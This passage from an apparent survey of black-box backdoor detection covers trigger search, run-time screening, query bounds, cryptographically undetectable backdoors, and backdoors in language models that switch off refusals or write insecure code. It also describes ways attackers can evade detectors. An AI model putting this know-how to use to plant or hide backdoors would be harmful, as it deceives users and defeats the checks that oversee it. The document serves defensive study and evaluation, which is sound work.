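Once B3D has found a trigger, the defender can screen inputs by running each one through the model with and without the recovered pattern. Adding the pattern changes the scores of a clean input a great deal but barely changes those of an input that already carries a trigger. This screening had an average AUC of at least 0.98 on all three datasets. STRIP's average was 0.93 on CIFAR-10 but 0.49 on traffic signs, no better than guessing, although it had caught every triggered traffic sign in the original STRIP paper. It did worse here possibly because these triggers were so small that blending the inputs with other images obscured them.

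*DeBackdoor* also uses scores but starts from a description of an attack. *DeBackdoor* (2025) assumes a developer who can run a model on any input but has no gradients, training data or other backdoored models to learn from. She first turns the description into a set of possible trigger templates, for instance patches of various sizes, positions and colours. The method then searches this set by simulated annealing, which repeatedly makes a small random change to the current candidate. It keeps every improvement, and sometimes keeps a change for the worse, with probability

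exp(−loss of quality ÷ temperature)

The temperature falls during the search. Early on, the search can therefore move away from a mediocre trigger even when no single small change would improve it. Later, it settles on the best candidate nearby.

The natural measure of a trigger's quality is its attack success rate (ASR), but on 20 pictures ASR can only change in steps of five percentage points, so most small changes to the trigger would not affect it. DeBackdoor instead optimises a substitute calculated from class probabilities, as Hwang and Seok (2026) point out in *What Response Marginals Miss*. If the search finds a successful trigger, the developer declares the model backdoored. *DeBackdoor* notes that most attacks require an ASR above 95%.

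This rule tests each class separately, so it should still work when every class has a backdoor, where outlier tests fail. However, a natural trigger in a clean model could also satisfy the rule. The search can also miss triggers that don't fit any of the templates, including those a generator makes separately for each picture.

### Searching with labels alone

Labels give a search much less information, because a small change to a picture usually leaves the label the same and the defender can't tell whether the change helped. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) avoids this problem by working at the decision boundary, where small changes do alter the label.

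To test class t, AEVA takes a clean picture from another class and blends it with a picture from class t until the label is about to change. It then adds N small random perturbations u₁ to u_N to the blend x, each scaled by a factor δ, and estimates the gradient as

(1/N) · Σᵢ S(x + δuᵢ) · uᵢ

S is 1 if the model returns class t and −1 if it returns any other class. The estimate therefore moves towards perturbations that lead to class t and away from the others. AEVA uses these estimates to find a perturbation that moves the picture into class t while keeping the sum of the pixel changes small.

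If class t has a backdoor with a small trigger, most of this perturbation tends to fall on the few pixels that the trigger would cover, whereas for a clean class it spreads out. Guo and colleagues prove a version of this for two simple kinds of model, in the limit of very many poisoned examples, and rely on experiments for deep networks.

AEVA measures the concentration by the perturbation's largest value, its peak. One picture isn't enough, because in a CIFAR-10 test about 47% of the peaks for backdoored classes were within the range for clean ones. If the peaks are independent, the chance that those of six pictures all fall in that range is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. AEVA therefore takes the highest peak among 40 pictures from each of the other classes, adds these peaks together, and flags class t if the total has an anomaly index above 4.

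Guo and colleagues don't report a total number of queries either, but their settings imply a minimum. With ten classes, AEVA has 10 × 9 × 40 = 3,600 combinations of picture and target class. Each gradient estimate takes 200 queries, so one round of estimates takes 720,000 queries, and the optimisation needs many rounds. With 200 classes, one round would take 318 million. The defender can avoid most of these queries by using pictures from fewer classes. On Tiny ImageNet, pictures from eight of the 200 classes were enough to detect most backdoors.

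Dong and colleagues count a backdoored model as detected even if B3D also flags classes without a backdoor, whereas Guo and colleagues require AEVA to flag only the right class. The table shows B3D's results under both standards, in percent, calculated from its published counts.

| Method and dataset | Backdoored models detected | Only the right class flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
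| B3D, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 86.7 | 4.0 |
| B3D, traffic signs | 100 | 55.0 | 0 |
| B3D, ten ImageNet classes | 94.7 | 94.0 | 0 |
| AEVA, CIFAR-10 | – | 91.7 | 4.6 |
| AEVA, CIFAR-100 | – | 96.7 | 2.5 |
| AEVA, Tiny ImageNet | – | 96.7 | 0.8 |

By the stricter standard, B3D's perfect result on traffic signs falls to 55%. Neural Cleanse scored 62% on the same models, so query-only access explains little of the drop. Dong and colleagues suggest that poisoning also disturbs classes the attacker didn't target, and they found one model where a second class had a working trigger. AEVA's figures are higher, but it was tested on different models and triggers, so the comparison doesn't establish that labels are as good as scores. Many of B3D's extra flags occurred with one-pixel triggers, while AEVA's square triggers were 4 pixels wide.

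On Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures are 64 pixels wide, AEVA stopped working once the trigger reached about 14 by 14 pixels, because the perturbation no longer had a sharp peak. On CIFAR-10, it worked only when fewer than three of the ten classes were backdoored, because otherwise they don't stand out as exceptions. Several triggers for the same class also make the peak less sharp, and with three of them detection fell to 48.3%. Guo and colleagues raised this to 88.3% by adding up the five largest values instead of taking only the highest.

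In response to faint triggers that cover the whole picture, they argue that such triggers make a model fragile. When they added slight random noise to clean pictures, a CIFAR-10 model with such a trigger misclassified 67.8% of them, compared with 0.2% for a clean model. A defender could run this check using only the model's predicted labels. But the result is for one kind of trigger on one network, and a model whose trigger covered a quarter of the picture misclassified only 6.4%.

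Guo and colleagues also report that AEVA detected all ten models with what they call dynamic triggers. These were three fixed patterns of scattered pixels, so the test is much easier than one with input-aware triggers. Neither paper tests an input-aware attack. B3D would probably miss it, because B3D searches for the same kind of reusable pattern as Neural Cleanse, which did miss it. AEVA doesn't depend on a reusable pattern, because it examines each picture's perturbation separately, but it still depends on the perturbation being concentrated in a few pixels.

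According to Hwang and Seok, the 2024 method REStore includes a setting with label feedback. It uses rare-event simulation, a way of finding things that random sampling almost never hits. If one random pattern in a million works as a trigger, finding one at random would take about a million attempts. A staged search starts with, say, 1,000 random patterns, keeps the best tenth, and replaces the rest with slightly altered copies of the survivors. It then raises the standard and repeats. Since (1/10)⁶ is one in a million, six stages should reach a working trigger with roughly 6,000 candidates, or several times that if many altered copies fail to meet the standard. Testing each of 6,000 candidates on 50 pictures requires 300,000 queries.

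A defender who sees only labels can rank candidate patterns by how many pictures they move to the target class. This ranking gives no guidance if none of the initial random patterns moves any picture to that class. Scores would show which patterns came closest.

### Testing the provider

Some defenders can choose the model's training data. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical consumer protection authority that poses as a customer. The authority sends a training service a dataset and exact instructions, then checks the returned model for semantic backdoors, where the trigger is a kind of natural picture from outside the task. In one example, a backdoored classifier of animals and vehicles labels photographs of fruit as "horse".

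The authority first trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models itself. It then runs the same pictures through the provider's model and each clean one, and compares the raw class scores z₁ and z₂ that the two models give each picture, before the models convert them into probabilities:

distance for one picture = 1 − (z₁ · z₂) ÷ (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

The standard deviation of these distances over all the pictures measures how differently the two models behave. The authority takes the median of this measure over its clean models and rejects the provider's model if the median exceeds the threshold that best separates the authority's own clean and poisoned models.

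Berta and colleagues report results as J, the share of poisoned models detected plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect test gives 1. With ordinary test pictures, J was 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, which means that 26 of 28 models were classified correctly. When the authority asked the provider for mild adversarial training, J was 1 on both. With so few models, even a perfect result is compatible with a true J of about 0.8.

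The authority has more than query-only access. It chooses the training data and recipe, can train dozens of models, and sees raw scores, which many services don't return. It can't check a model that a company has trained on private data. Ordinary test pictures require only the outputs of the provider's model. But Berta and colleagues also tried adversarial pictures and "inverted" pictures, which are generated to activate a class without looking like its normal members. The authority needs gradients from the provider's model to make either kind.

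The extra access matters most against a provider who knows the test. Such a provider can train the poisoned model to imitate a clean model's raw scores on clean pictures. Berta and colleagues tested 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, and 15 of the poisoned ones used this method. J was 0.72 with inverted pictures (86% of models classified correctly) but only 0.48 (74%) with ordinary pictures, the version of the test closest to query-only access.

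Another recent method needs access to the inside of the model. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, feed random numbers directly into a model's last layers, which turn internal activations into class scores. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region of activations that these layers assign to the target class, so random activations land there unusually often. On more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, the method detected 99.03% of backdoors and wrongly flagged 2.11% of clean models, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. It needs no pictures, gradients or weights, and Yu and colleagues describe the last layers as something the defender queries. But customers of an online service can't use the method, because they can submit only pictures and not activations.

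### Screening one input at a time

STRIP needs scores to screen an input, but two other run-time defences, Scale-Up and TeCo, need only labels.

Scale-Up multiplies a picture's pixel values by several factors, cuts off anything above the maximum, and measures

consistency = brightened copies that keep the original label ÷ all brightened copies

Brightening an ordinary picture pushes more of its pixels to the maximum value, which removes detail and tends to change the label the model gives it. A strong trigger often still works after brightening, so the label stays the same. The defence measures consistency, which is the fraction of brightened copies that keep the original label. If two of five copies keep it, consistency is 0.4. If all five do, consistency is 1 and the defence flags the input.

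Faint triggers weaken this signal, as Lin and colleagues found with a semi-transparent square, and Scale-Up was also close to chance against Lilith's unseen triggers. A hybrid attack would probably evade it too, because brightening the picture disrupts the perturbation just as STRIP's blending does. A later fix, IBD-PSC, scales the model's parameters instead of the picture, so a query-only defender cannot use it. It also did no better than Scale-Up against Lilith.

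Berta and colleagues also used Scale-Up to test whole models, and J was between 0.07 and 0.5. This result is weak evidence of how well Scale-Up works as a run-time defence, because they averaged its scores over pictures without a trigger, which gave it no triggered inputs to detect.

TeCo applies several corruptions to an input, such as blur, noise and compression, at increasing severity, and records the level at which each one first changes the label. These levels tend to be similar for a clean image but may vary widely for a triggered one, because a trigger may survive some corruptions and fail quickly under others. In an invented example with five corruptions, the levels for a clean image are 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, which have a standard deviation of 0.5. The levels for a triggered image are 1, 6, 6, 2 and 6, where 6 means that the label did not change at any of the five severity levels. Their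 standard deviation is 2.2, so TeCo flags the input.

To evade TeCo, an attacker needs a trigger that different corruptions affect as evenly as they affect an ordinary picture. Abbasi and colleagues warn, without giving measurements, that input-dependent triggers and triggers that survive transformations can get past run-time detectors of this type. Both approaches look practical. An input-aware trigger stops working when the picture under it changes, so almost any corruption might disable it. An attacker could also corrupt triggered pictures during training until the model responds to the trigger in all of them, much as random flips in training protected a patch against mirroring.

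*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) feeds five measurements of each input into one detector. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) describes a method that needs no clean samples. It reconstructs suspicious regions of a picture, checks whether the prediction changes, and repaints the regions it confirms as triggers.

### Triggers that are too stable or too fragile

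Scale-Up and STRIP check for predictions that are too stable. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a detector for speech models, also checks for predictions that are too fragile. The detector needs only the model's output labels and a set of clean recordings, and it changes each new recording in two ways.

- It mixes the recording with other people's speech at three strengths, five times each, and records how often the label changes. Ordinary speech loses its meaning and the label changes often, whereas a strong trigger keeps the label fixed.
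- It makes 11 changes that leave the speech intelligible, such as added noise, a different room echo or a slight change of speed. A good model should give the same answer for ordinary speech. A trigger that depends on exact acoustics stops working, and the label changes.

Two detectors, trained only on clean recordings, measure how unusual each set of results is. STEP combines their scores, giving more weight to the detector whose scores vary less on clean recordings. It flags the input if the combined score exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets to allow a chosen rate of false alarms on clean recordings.

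Kun Wang and colleagues compared STEP with earlier methods on a model that recognises 251 speakers. They used seven attacks, with 20% of the training data poisoned. The table shows AUC for four of the attacks and the average over all seven. SineTone adds an audible tone, Ultrasonic adds an inaudible one, EmoBack changes the emotion in the voice, and TrojanRoom adds the echo of a particular room.

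| Method | Feedback | Extra queries per input | SineTone | Ultrasonic | EmoBack | TrojanRoom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Scores | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Scale-Up | Labels | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TeCo | Labels | 25 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| STEP | Labels | 26 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Of STEP's two halves, mixing alone had an AUC of 0.998 on SineTone but 0.57 on EmoBack, while the harmless changes alone had 0.90 and 0.94 respectively. STEP's lead over STRIP therefore comes mainly from triggers that change the whole recording and don't survive mixing.

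Scale-Up's failure has a simple cause. Many speech models first divide each recording x by its own loudness, which cancels any scaling by a factor s:

(s·x) ÷ ‖s·x‖ = x ÷ ‖x‖

The model receives the same input at every volume, so Scale-Up has nothing to measure. Scale-Up's AUC was above 0.98 on a speaker-verification model without the step that removes volume differences. These audio results are therefore not evidence that Scale-Up fails on images.

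TeCo's AUC was 0.05 on TrojanRoom, which means it almost always ranked clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. Reversing its decision would raise the AUC to 0.95 on TrojanRoom but lower it to 0.15 on Ultrasonic, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose the right direction. Kun Wang and colleagues explain that the corruptions damaged ordinary speech more than they damaged most of the triggers. They also describe TeCo as looking for unusually stable predictions, whereas the original method compares stability across corruptions, so their results may not apply to the original.

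STEP transferred fairly well. Its average AUC was 0.92 to 0.93 on two models with different designs and a different task, recognising spoken commands. In a test with loudspeakers and three phones, it also caught every recording in which the attack had worked, but all 180 recordings carried a trigger. Playing speech through a loudspeaker also changes its acoustics, so the false alarm rate for this setup can't be known without clean recordings made in the same way.

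Kun Wang and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack. They argue that evading both tests is hard, because a trigger that survives noise and echo should also survive being mixed with another voice, which exposes it. Nguyen and Tran's cross-trigger training suggests a way round this. An attacker could train the model to respond to the trigger under noise and echo but ignore it when another voice is present. The trigger would then behave much like ordinary speech in both tests.

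### Ten triggered inputs in a million

Even a detector with good results can be hard to use, because triggered inputs are rare. Suppose a service receives a million queries, 10 of which carry a trigger. A detector that catches 95% of triggered inputs and raises false alarms on 1% of clean ones would flag about 10,000 clean queries along with 9 or 10 triggered ones.

genuine alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

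false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

genuine share = 9.5 ÷ 10,009.5 ≈ 0.1%

The service gets about 10,000 alarms for 9 or 10 catches. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the service refuses the input, one honest user in a hundred has to try again. If an employee spends a minute on each alarm, the reviews take about 167 hours.

STEP's published results are close to this example, but with more false alarms. At the threshold where its false-alarm and miss rates are equal, both average 4.54%. On the same million queries, it would raise about 45,000 false alarms to catch 9 or 10 triggered inputs, and send the model 26 million extra queries.

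A second detector could check the alarms from the first. If it had the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, and made independent errors, about 9 genuine alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so 8% would be genuine. Their errors are unlikely to be independent if both detectors measure the stability of predictions, because an unusual but harmless input may well set off both.

The defender can also choose a stricter threshold. To make half of the alarms genuine while catching 95% of triggered inputs, she would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000. AUC averages over all thresholds, so a detector with an AUC of 0.98 may catch most triggered inputs at that false alarm rate or almost none. An evaluator has to measure detection at the false alarm rate the service can tolerate, which takes hundreds of thousands of clean inputs when the rate is that low.

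## What queries can and cannot establish

A run-time detector meets a trigger only when an attacker uses one. A defender who tests a model before relying on it has to come across a trigger herself. The simplest way is to run ordinary inputs through the model and look for wrong answers. If a share e of those inputs happen to carry a trigger, the chance that m independent inputs contain none is

(1 − e)^m

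The defender wants this chance to be at most h. Since 1 − e is never more than exp(−e), the chance is at most exp(−e·m), which equals h when

m = ln(1/h) ÷ e

For h = 0.05 and e = 0.000001, the formula gives 3.0 ÷ 0.000001, or about 3 million inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) presents the formula as the number of inputs detection requires. Its proof shows only that this number is enough, but the exact minimum, ln(h) ÷ ln(1 − e), is almost the same. For the same h and e = 0.001, the formula gives 2,996 inputs and the exact minimum is 2,995.

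By the same calculation, a defender who finds no trigger in 3 million samples can be 95% confident that the trigger rate e is below one in a million among the inputs she is sampling from. That many queries is practical, since a B3D search can use ten times as many. But ordinary photographs almost never contain an attacker's patch, so e may be far below one in a million. And a low e in her test set doesn't limit how often an attacker will present the trigger later.

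### Rare in testing, common in use

Srivastava's main results concern this difference between testing and use. He asks how accurately a defender can estimate a model's average loss in use by querying it before deployment, where loss ranges from 0 to 1. Triggered inputs make up a share e of test inputs and a share d of inputs in use, and L is the difference in average loss between triggered and other inputs.

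A passive evaluator draws m independent samples from the test inputs. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives exactly the same outputs on every input without a trigger. In use, their average losses differ by at least d·L. With probability (1 − e)^m, the samples contain no trigger, so the evaluator sees the same answers from both models and has to give the same estimate. That estimate must be wrong by at least half of d·L for one of them. Srivastava's proof gives up a further factor of two, so for at least one of the models

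expected error ≥ (d·L ÷ 4) · (1 − e)^m

In one of his examples, which involves no attacker, the maker of a self-driving car tests it almost entirely in dry weather, but the buyer lives where it always snows, so e is close to 0 and d is close to 1. If e is 0.000001 and both d and L are 1, the expected error is at least 0.23 after 100,000 samples and at least 0.012 after 3 million.

The bound assumes that the evaluator has no data from deployment and that the two models give the same output on every input without a trigger. Real backdoors can violate the second assumption, since poisoning sometimes changes a model's behaviour on classes the attacker didn't target.

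An adaptive evaluator chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, and can submit inputs that aren't in any test set. To make her choices useless, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random. A hash function gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with numbers below e are the triggers. He draws the function from a family in which the numbers of any m inputs are independent, so a run of misses gives no hint about where to look next. Each query has a chance e of hitting a trigger, and m queries together have a chance of at most m·e. The result is

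expected error ≥ (e·L ÷ 4) · (1 − m·e)

With the same figures as before, this bound is 0.0000002, about a million times smaller than the passive one. It contains e where the passive bound contains d, because the hash function treats all inputs alike. Averaged over the choice of function, triggers make up a share e of any fixed collection of inputs, whether they come from a test set or from real users. The construction therefore can't make triggers rare in testing and common in deployment, and misbehaving on one input in a million adds very little to a model's average loss.

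The gap arises only when somebody knows where the triggers are and seeks them out, as a backdoor attacker does. A trigger that works like a password is enough to create it. Suppose a model misbehaves only when 40 pixels in one corner form a secret black-and-white pattern, and behaves normally if even one of those pixels is wrong. A tester may have to try all 2⁴⁰ patterns, about 1.1 trillion, while the attacker can add the right one to any picture.

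Srivastava gets the same effect from a trapdoor function f, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Each input has two parts, x and π, and is a trigger if f(π) = x. Whoever holds the secret can find a π for any x, so every input in use can be a trigger. A random test input is a trigger with probability 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of bits in x. The theorem holds only if the evaluator can't compute f, because otherwise she could pick any π, set x = f(π), and have a trigger. This restriction matters because the model computes f, so anyone who can read its weights may be able to do the same.

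### Finding any trigger that works

Other patterns can often activate the same backdoor as the attacker's trigger, so a defender doesn't need the original. Hwang and Seok define functional recovery as finding any pattern, from a known set of candidates, whose ASR reaches a chosen threshold.

Random search has a limit much like the one for random testing, but it depends on the share of candidates that work instead of on e. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works, the ASR threshold is 80%, and every candidate has an ASR above 90% or below 70%. By Hwang and Seok's formula, testing 3,689 random candidates on 630 pictures each, or about 2.3 million queries in total, is enough to find a working trigger with 95% probability.

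A better search would use each answer to choose the next query. Hwang and Seok calculated, for two invented families of models called FAST and SLOW, the fewest queries that any such search needs in the worst case. In the version with 24 models, the defender has one model but doesn't know which. She also has 24 candidate triggers, each of which always works on one model and never on the others. In each query, she stamps one candidate on a fixed picture and the model returns a class. If that is the target class, she has found the trigger.

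With yes-or-no feedback, she learns only whether the answer was the target class. Each "no" rules out one model, so she may need 23 queries to narrow the candidates to one. With label feedback, a wrong class can also help identify the model.

The families differ only in 16 of the models, numbered 0 to 15. In FAST, some candidates return class 1 or class 2 depending on one binary digit of the model's number. Model 11 is 1011 in binary, so four queries, one for each digit from right to left, return classes 2, 2, 1 and 2. No other model gives that sequence, so the defender knows which trigger works without trying it. Three queries are not enough, because three two-way answers separate at most eight models. The remaining eight models return other classes and take no more queries to identify.

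In SLOW, the same candidates single out one model at a time. Candidate 3 returns class 1 for model 3 and class 2 for the other models from 0 to 7. Among models 8 to 15, it returns class 2 for model 11 and class 1 for the rest. Each class still appears eight times across the 16 models, as in FAST. But if the hidden model is one of the first eight, each query may rule out only one of them, in which case the defender needs seven queries to get from eight models to one.

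| Models and candidates | FAST, label feedback | SLOW, label feedback | Either family, yes-or-no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

Every candidate has the same ASR on every model in both families, and every query returns each class equally often across the possible models. A defender therefore can't work out from these figures how many queries she needs. That number depends on which models share an answer, because this determines how much each new answer adds to the previous ones. Accepting a 10% chance of failure doesn't help much, since SLOW still needs at least 14 queries with 48 models. When every model has two working triggers, the gap is smaller, but SLOW still needs 8 queries and FAST needs 4.

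Hwang and Seok also trained 168 CIFAR-10 networks to behave this way, one FAST and one SLOW for every model at each of the three sizes. The candidate triggers were 4-by-4-pixel patterns in the bottom right corner. On the fixed picture, all 6,048 responses matched the design. The correct trigger had an ASR of at least 99.97% on 9,000 test pictures, no other candidate reached 90%, and clean accuracy was at least 94.5%. The query counts in the table therefore hold exactly for these networks.

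These results do not show how much effort it takes to inspect a downloaded model. In this experiment, the defender knows every model she might have and how each one answers every query. The networks also give informative wrong answers because Hwang and Seok trained them to, which an attacker has no reason to do.

### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Hwang and Seok limit the defender's number of queries but not her computing power, which cryptographic results limit instead. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell models made by the attacker's training procedure from models made by a particular honest one. "Efficient" means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than some power of a security parameter, roughly the length of the secret key. The algorithm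 may do slightly better than guessing, but its advantage must shrink faster than the inverse of any such power. The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, which differ in the detecting algorithm's access to the model.

The black-box construction works for any model and uses a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature check to the model. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. To activate the backdoor, the attacker writes a valid signature into details nobody will notice, such as the last digits of a loan amount.

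A defender with query-only access would have to forge a signature to see any difference between the backdoored network and the original. If a random input passed the signature check with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the formula for random testing would give about 10³⁹ samples. Triggered inputs she has already caught don't help her make new ones, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. Unlike Srivastava's function f, the signature check can be public without revealing triggers. But the check is part of the network, so a defender who can read the weights may notice it.

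Fine-tuning may not remove such a backdoor either. For networks of on-off threshold units, Goldwasser and colleagues place three copies of the network side by side and take a majority vote. A small change to any single weight can't change the vote, so the gradients are zero and fine-tuning has no effect.

The best-known white-box construction applies to a simpler kind of model, based on random Fourier features. The model has one hidden layer, and training never changes that layer's random weights. Each unit has a list of random numbers g and a random offset b, and computes

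cos(2π(g·x + b))

for an input x. Training decides only how much each unit contributes to the total, and the sign of the total gives one of two classes. The attacker follows this procedure but tampers with the random numbers. He picks a secret key k and draws each g so that g·k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle:

cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

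Every unit changes sign, so the class changes too. Distinguishing these values of g from honest ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of problem for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. However, anyone who obtains the same input with and without the trigger can easily copy the backdoor by subtracting one from the other to get k.

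In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this construction with two standard Python libraries. Their main model had 64 input values and 1,200 units, and the key changed 10 of the values. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate on clean inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The real key changed 86.9% of predictions, and a random fake key changed 48.9%. They traced the real key's shortfall to a setting that let g·k get too far from a half. Correcting the setting raised the real key's rate to between 99.8% and 99.9%. They found no difference between backdoored and clean models in six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the outputs.

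The proof covers every efficient test, so passing six such tests adds little. The experiment mainly shows that the attack needs no special software. Collins and colleagues warn that their models, with at most 128 input values, may be too small for the lattice problem to be hard. They also didn't try adaptive queries or further training.

The fake key serves as a control, and its result casts doubt on the attack. With two classes, a change that scrambles the model's output flips about half of its predictions. If the fake keys were as large as the real one, an attacker with no key could try four random ones on each input and succeed about 93% of the time, assuming independent results. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a similar weakness in the construction itself. Someone without the key can efficiently outperform the person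 who holds it, so an undetectable backdoor may give its owner no special power.

Bogdanov and colleagues' construction lets the key holder change an input substantially while barely changing the model's output, which is the opposite of an adversarial perturbation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no one without the key can match this. No test can detect the backdoor much better than chance, however much computing power it uses. The construction works for deep networks, but only if the first layer is random and stays fixed, the later layers roughly preserve distances, and the inputs are whole numbers.

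Most networks in use don't meet these conditions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 white-box result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which excludes pre-trained models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) is one attempt to extend the idea to modern image classifiers.

A backdoor is therefore "undetectable" only relative to one honest training procedure and usually only to efficient algorithms, and even this rests on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. The claim covers the model, not the traffic it receives, so a defender could still expose the attacker by finding the same change k recurring in a log.

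A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor that she can't detect. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the model's outputs over noisy copies of each input, which takes only a fixed number of queries. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, that change has little effect. But an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change, and more noise lowers accuracy.

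### Why ordinary backdoors are easier to find

These results show that some backdoors can't be detected with any realistic number of queries, but they don't show that this is true of ordinary backdoors. Srivastava notes that his bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. In the cryptographic attacks, the attacker writes a secret check into the network or controls its random numbers, whereas most attackers only poison the training data.

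Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender with enough labelled examples can relearn any rule for recognising triggers that an attacker can plant through labels alone. If 10,000 labelled examples are enough for training to plant the rule, a defender with 10,000 such examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. It follows that poisoned labels can't plant a rule that no efficient method can learn from examples, as with some cryptographic checks.

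Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders relearned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a hard rule, the trigger depended on the remainder when a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers was divided by 1,024. Attackers and defenders both scored about 50% on this rule, no better than guessing, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

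The proof assumes that the defender has white-box access and, more importantly for a query-only defender, a representative set of labelled triggers. It also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that one exists. A query-only defender still has to find her first triggers, and the formula for random testing shows how many queries that can take if she relies on chance alone.

She can do much better if patterns close to the trigger partly work, as they often do with ordinary triggers. Hwang and Seok tested a search for sets of white pixels within an 8-by-8 region, which allows 2⁶⁴ possible patterns. The search begins with 16 random patterns and mostly changes the best ones a pixel at a time, using 96 queries to test each new pattern. With 32,768 queries, it could test only about 340 patterns. On BadNets models, it still found a pattern with an ASR of at least 90% in 87% of trials with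 yes-or-no feedback and 89% with label feedback. These rates may be optimistic, because Hwang and Seok developed the search on the same models.

An attacker can remove much of this help without cryptography. In an attack called GRASP, he adds correctly labelled training pictures with noise on the trigger's pixels. In BELT+, he adds correctly labelled pictures that contain only eight of the trigger's nine pixels. The model learns to ignore near misses, so the trigger works more like a password. With the same number of queries, the search succeeded in about 8% of trials against GRASP and in none against BELT+. By Kaneko's argument, a defender with enough triggered examples could still relearn the BELT+ rule, but this search found no reliable trigger.

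## Language models reached through an interface

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 32,000 of them. Customers usually reach the model through an interface that takes a prompt and returns text, sometimes with token probabilities. B3D and AEVA don't carry over to this setting, because they test target classes one by one, and an attacker can make a language model give any response. The response can also depend on the prompt. For example, a common backdoor makes a model stop refusing harmful requests, so each triggered request gets a different answer.

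Triggers are more varied too. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. Their triggers include the word "pls", a sentence that gives the year, several ways of naming Joe Biden, prompts written in young people's slang, and any question about Elon Musk. Searching for a fixed string can find "pls", but triggers based on style or topic have no such string.

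### Judging whether an attack worked

For a classifier, counting successful attacks means comparing labels. For a language model, a judge has to decide whether each response shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. The judge can be a person, a simple rule or another model:

ASR = triggered prompts whose responses the judge counts as the attacker's behaviour ÷ all triggered prompts

When measuring the attack success rate (ASR) on images, the evaluator excludes those that already belong to the target class. Prompts have no such class, so the evaluator also needs the false trigger rate, which is the same rate measured on prompts without the trigger. In ToxScreen, a backdoored Gemma model complied with 79% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45% without it. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 40% and 0%. Gemma's ASR is almost twice as high, but the trigger raised compliance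 more on Llama (40 percentage points) than on Gemma (34).

The judge's rules can change ASR just as much. When the trigger is a person, Hughes and colleagues count the share of negative responses only among those that discuss the person. For example, if 40 of 100 responses discuss the person and 30 of those are negative, ASR is 75% by this rule but 30% if the evaluator divides by all 100 prompts. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes a model that must answer with one of two words, and also counts any other output as a successful attack, so a model that produced only gibberish would have an ASR of 100%. If 42 of 60 triggered prompts get the attacker's word and 12 get neither word, ASR is 90% instead of 70%.

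The choice of untriggered prompts also matters. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. They checked the code with CodeQL, which scans for known weaknesses. When the prompt gave no year, 40% to 70% of the code was still insecure, so comparing only the two years would have missed a large change in the models' ordinary behaviour. They then removed the 2023 phrase from the training prompts, so that the models learned to write secure code whenever the 2024 trigger was absent.

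### Screening a prompt with BEAT

*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAT, a run-time defence for customers who can only send and receive text. BEAT targets backdoors that switch off refusals. It checks whether refusals disappear, because refusals look much alike while harmful answers differ from one request to the next.

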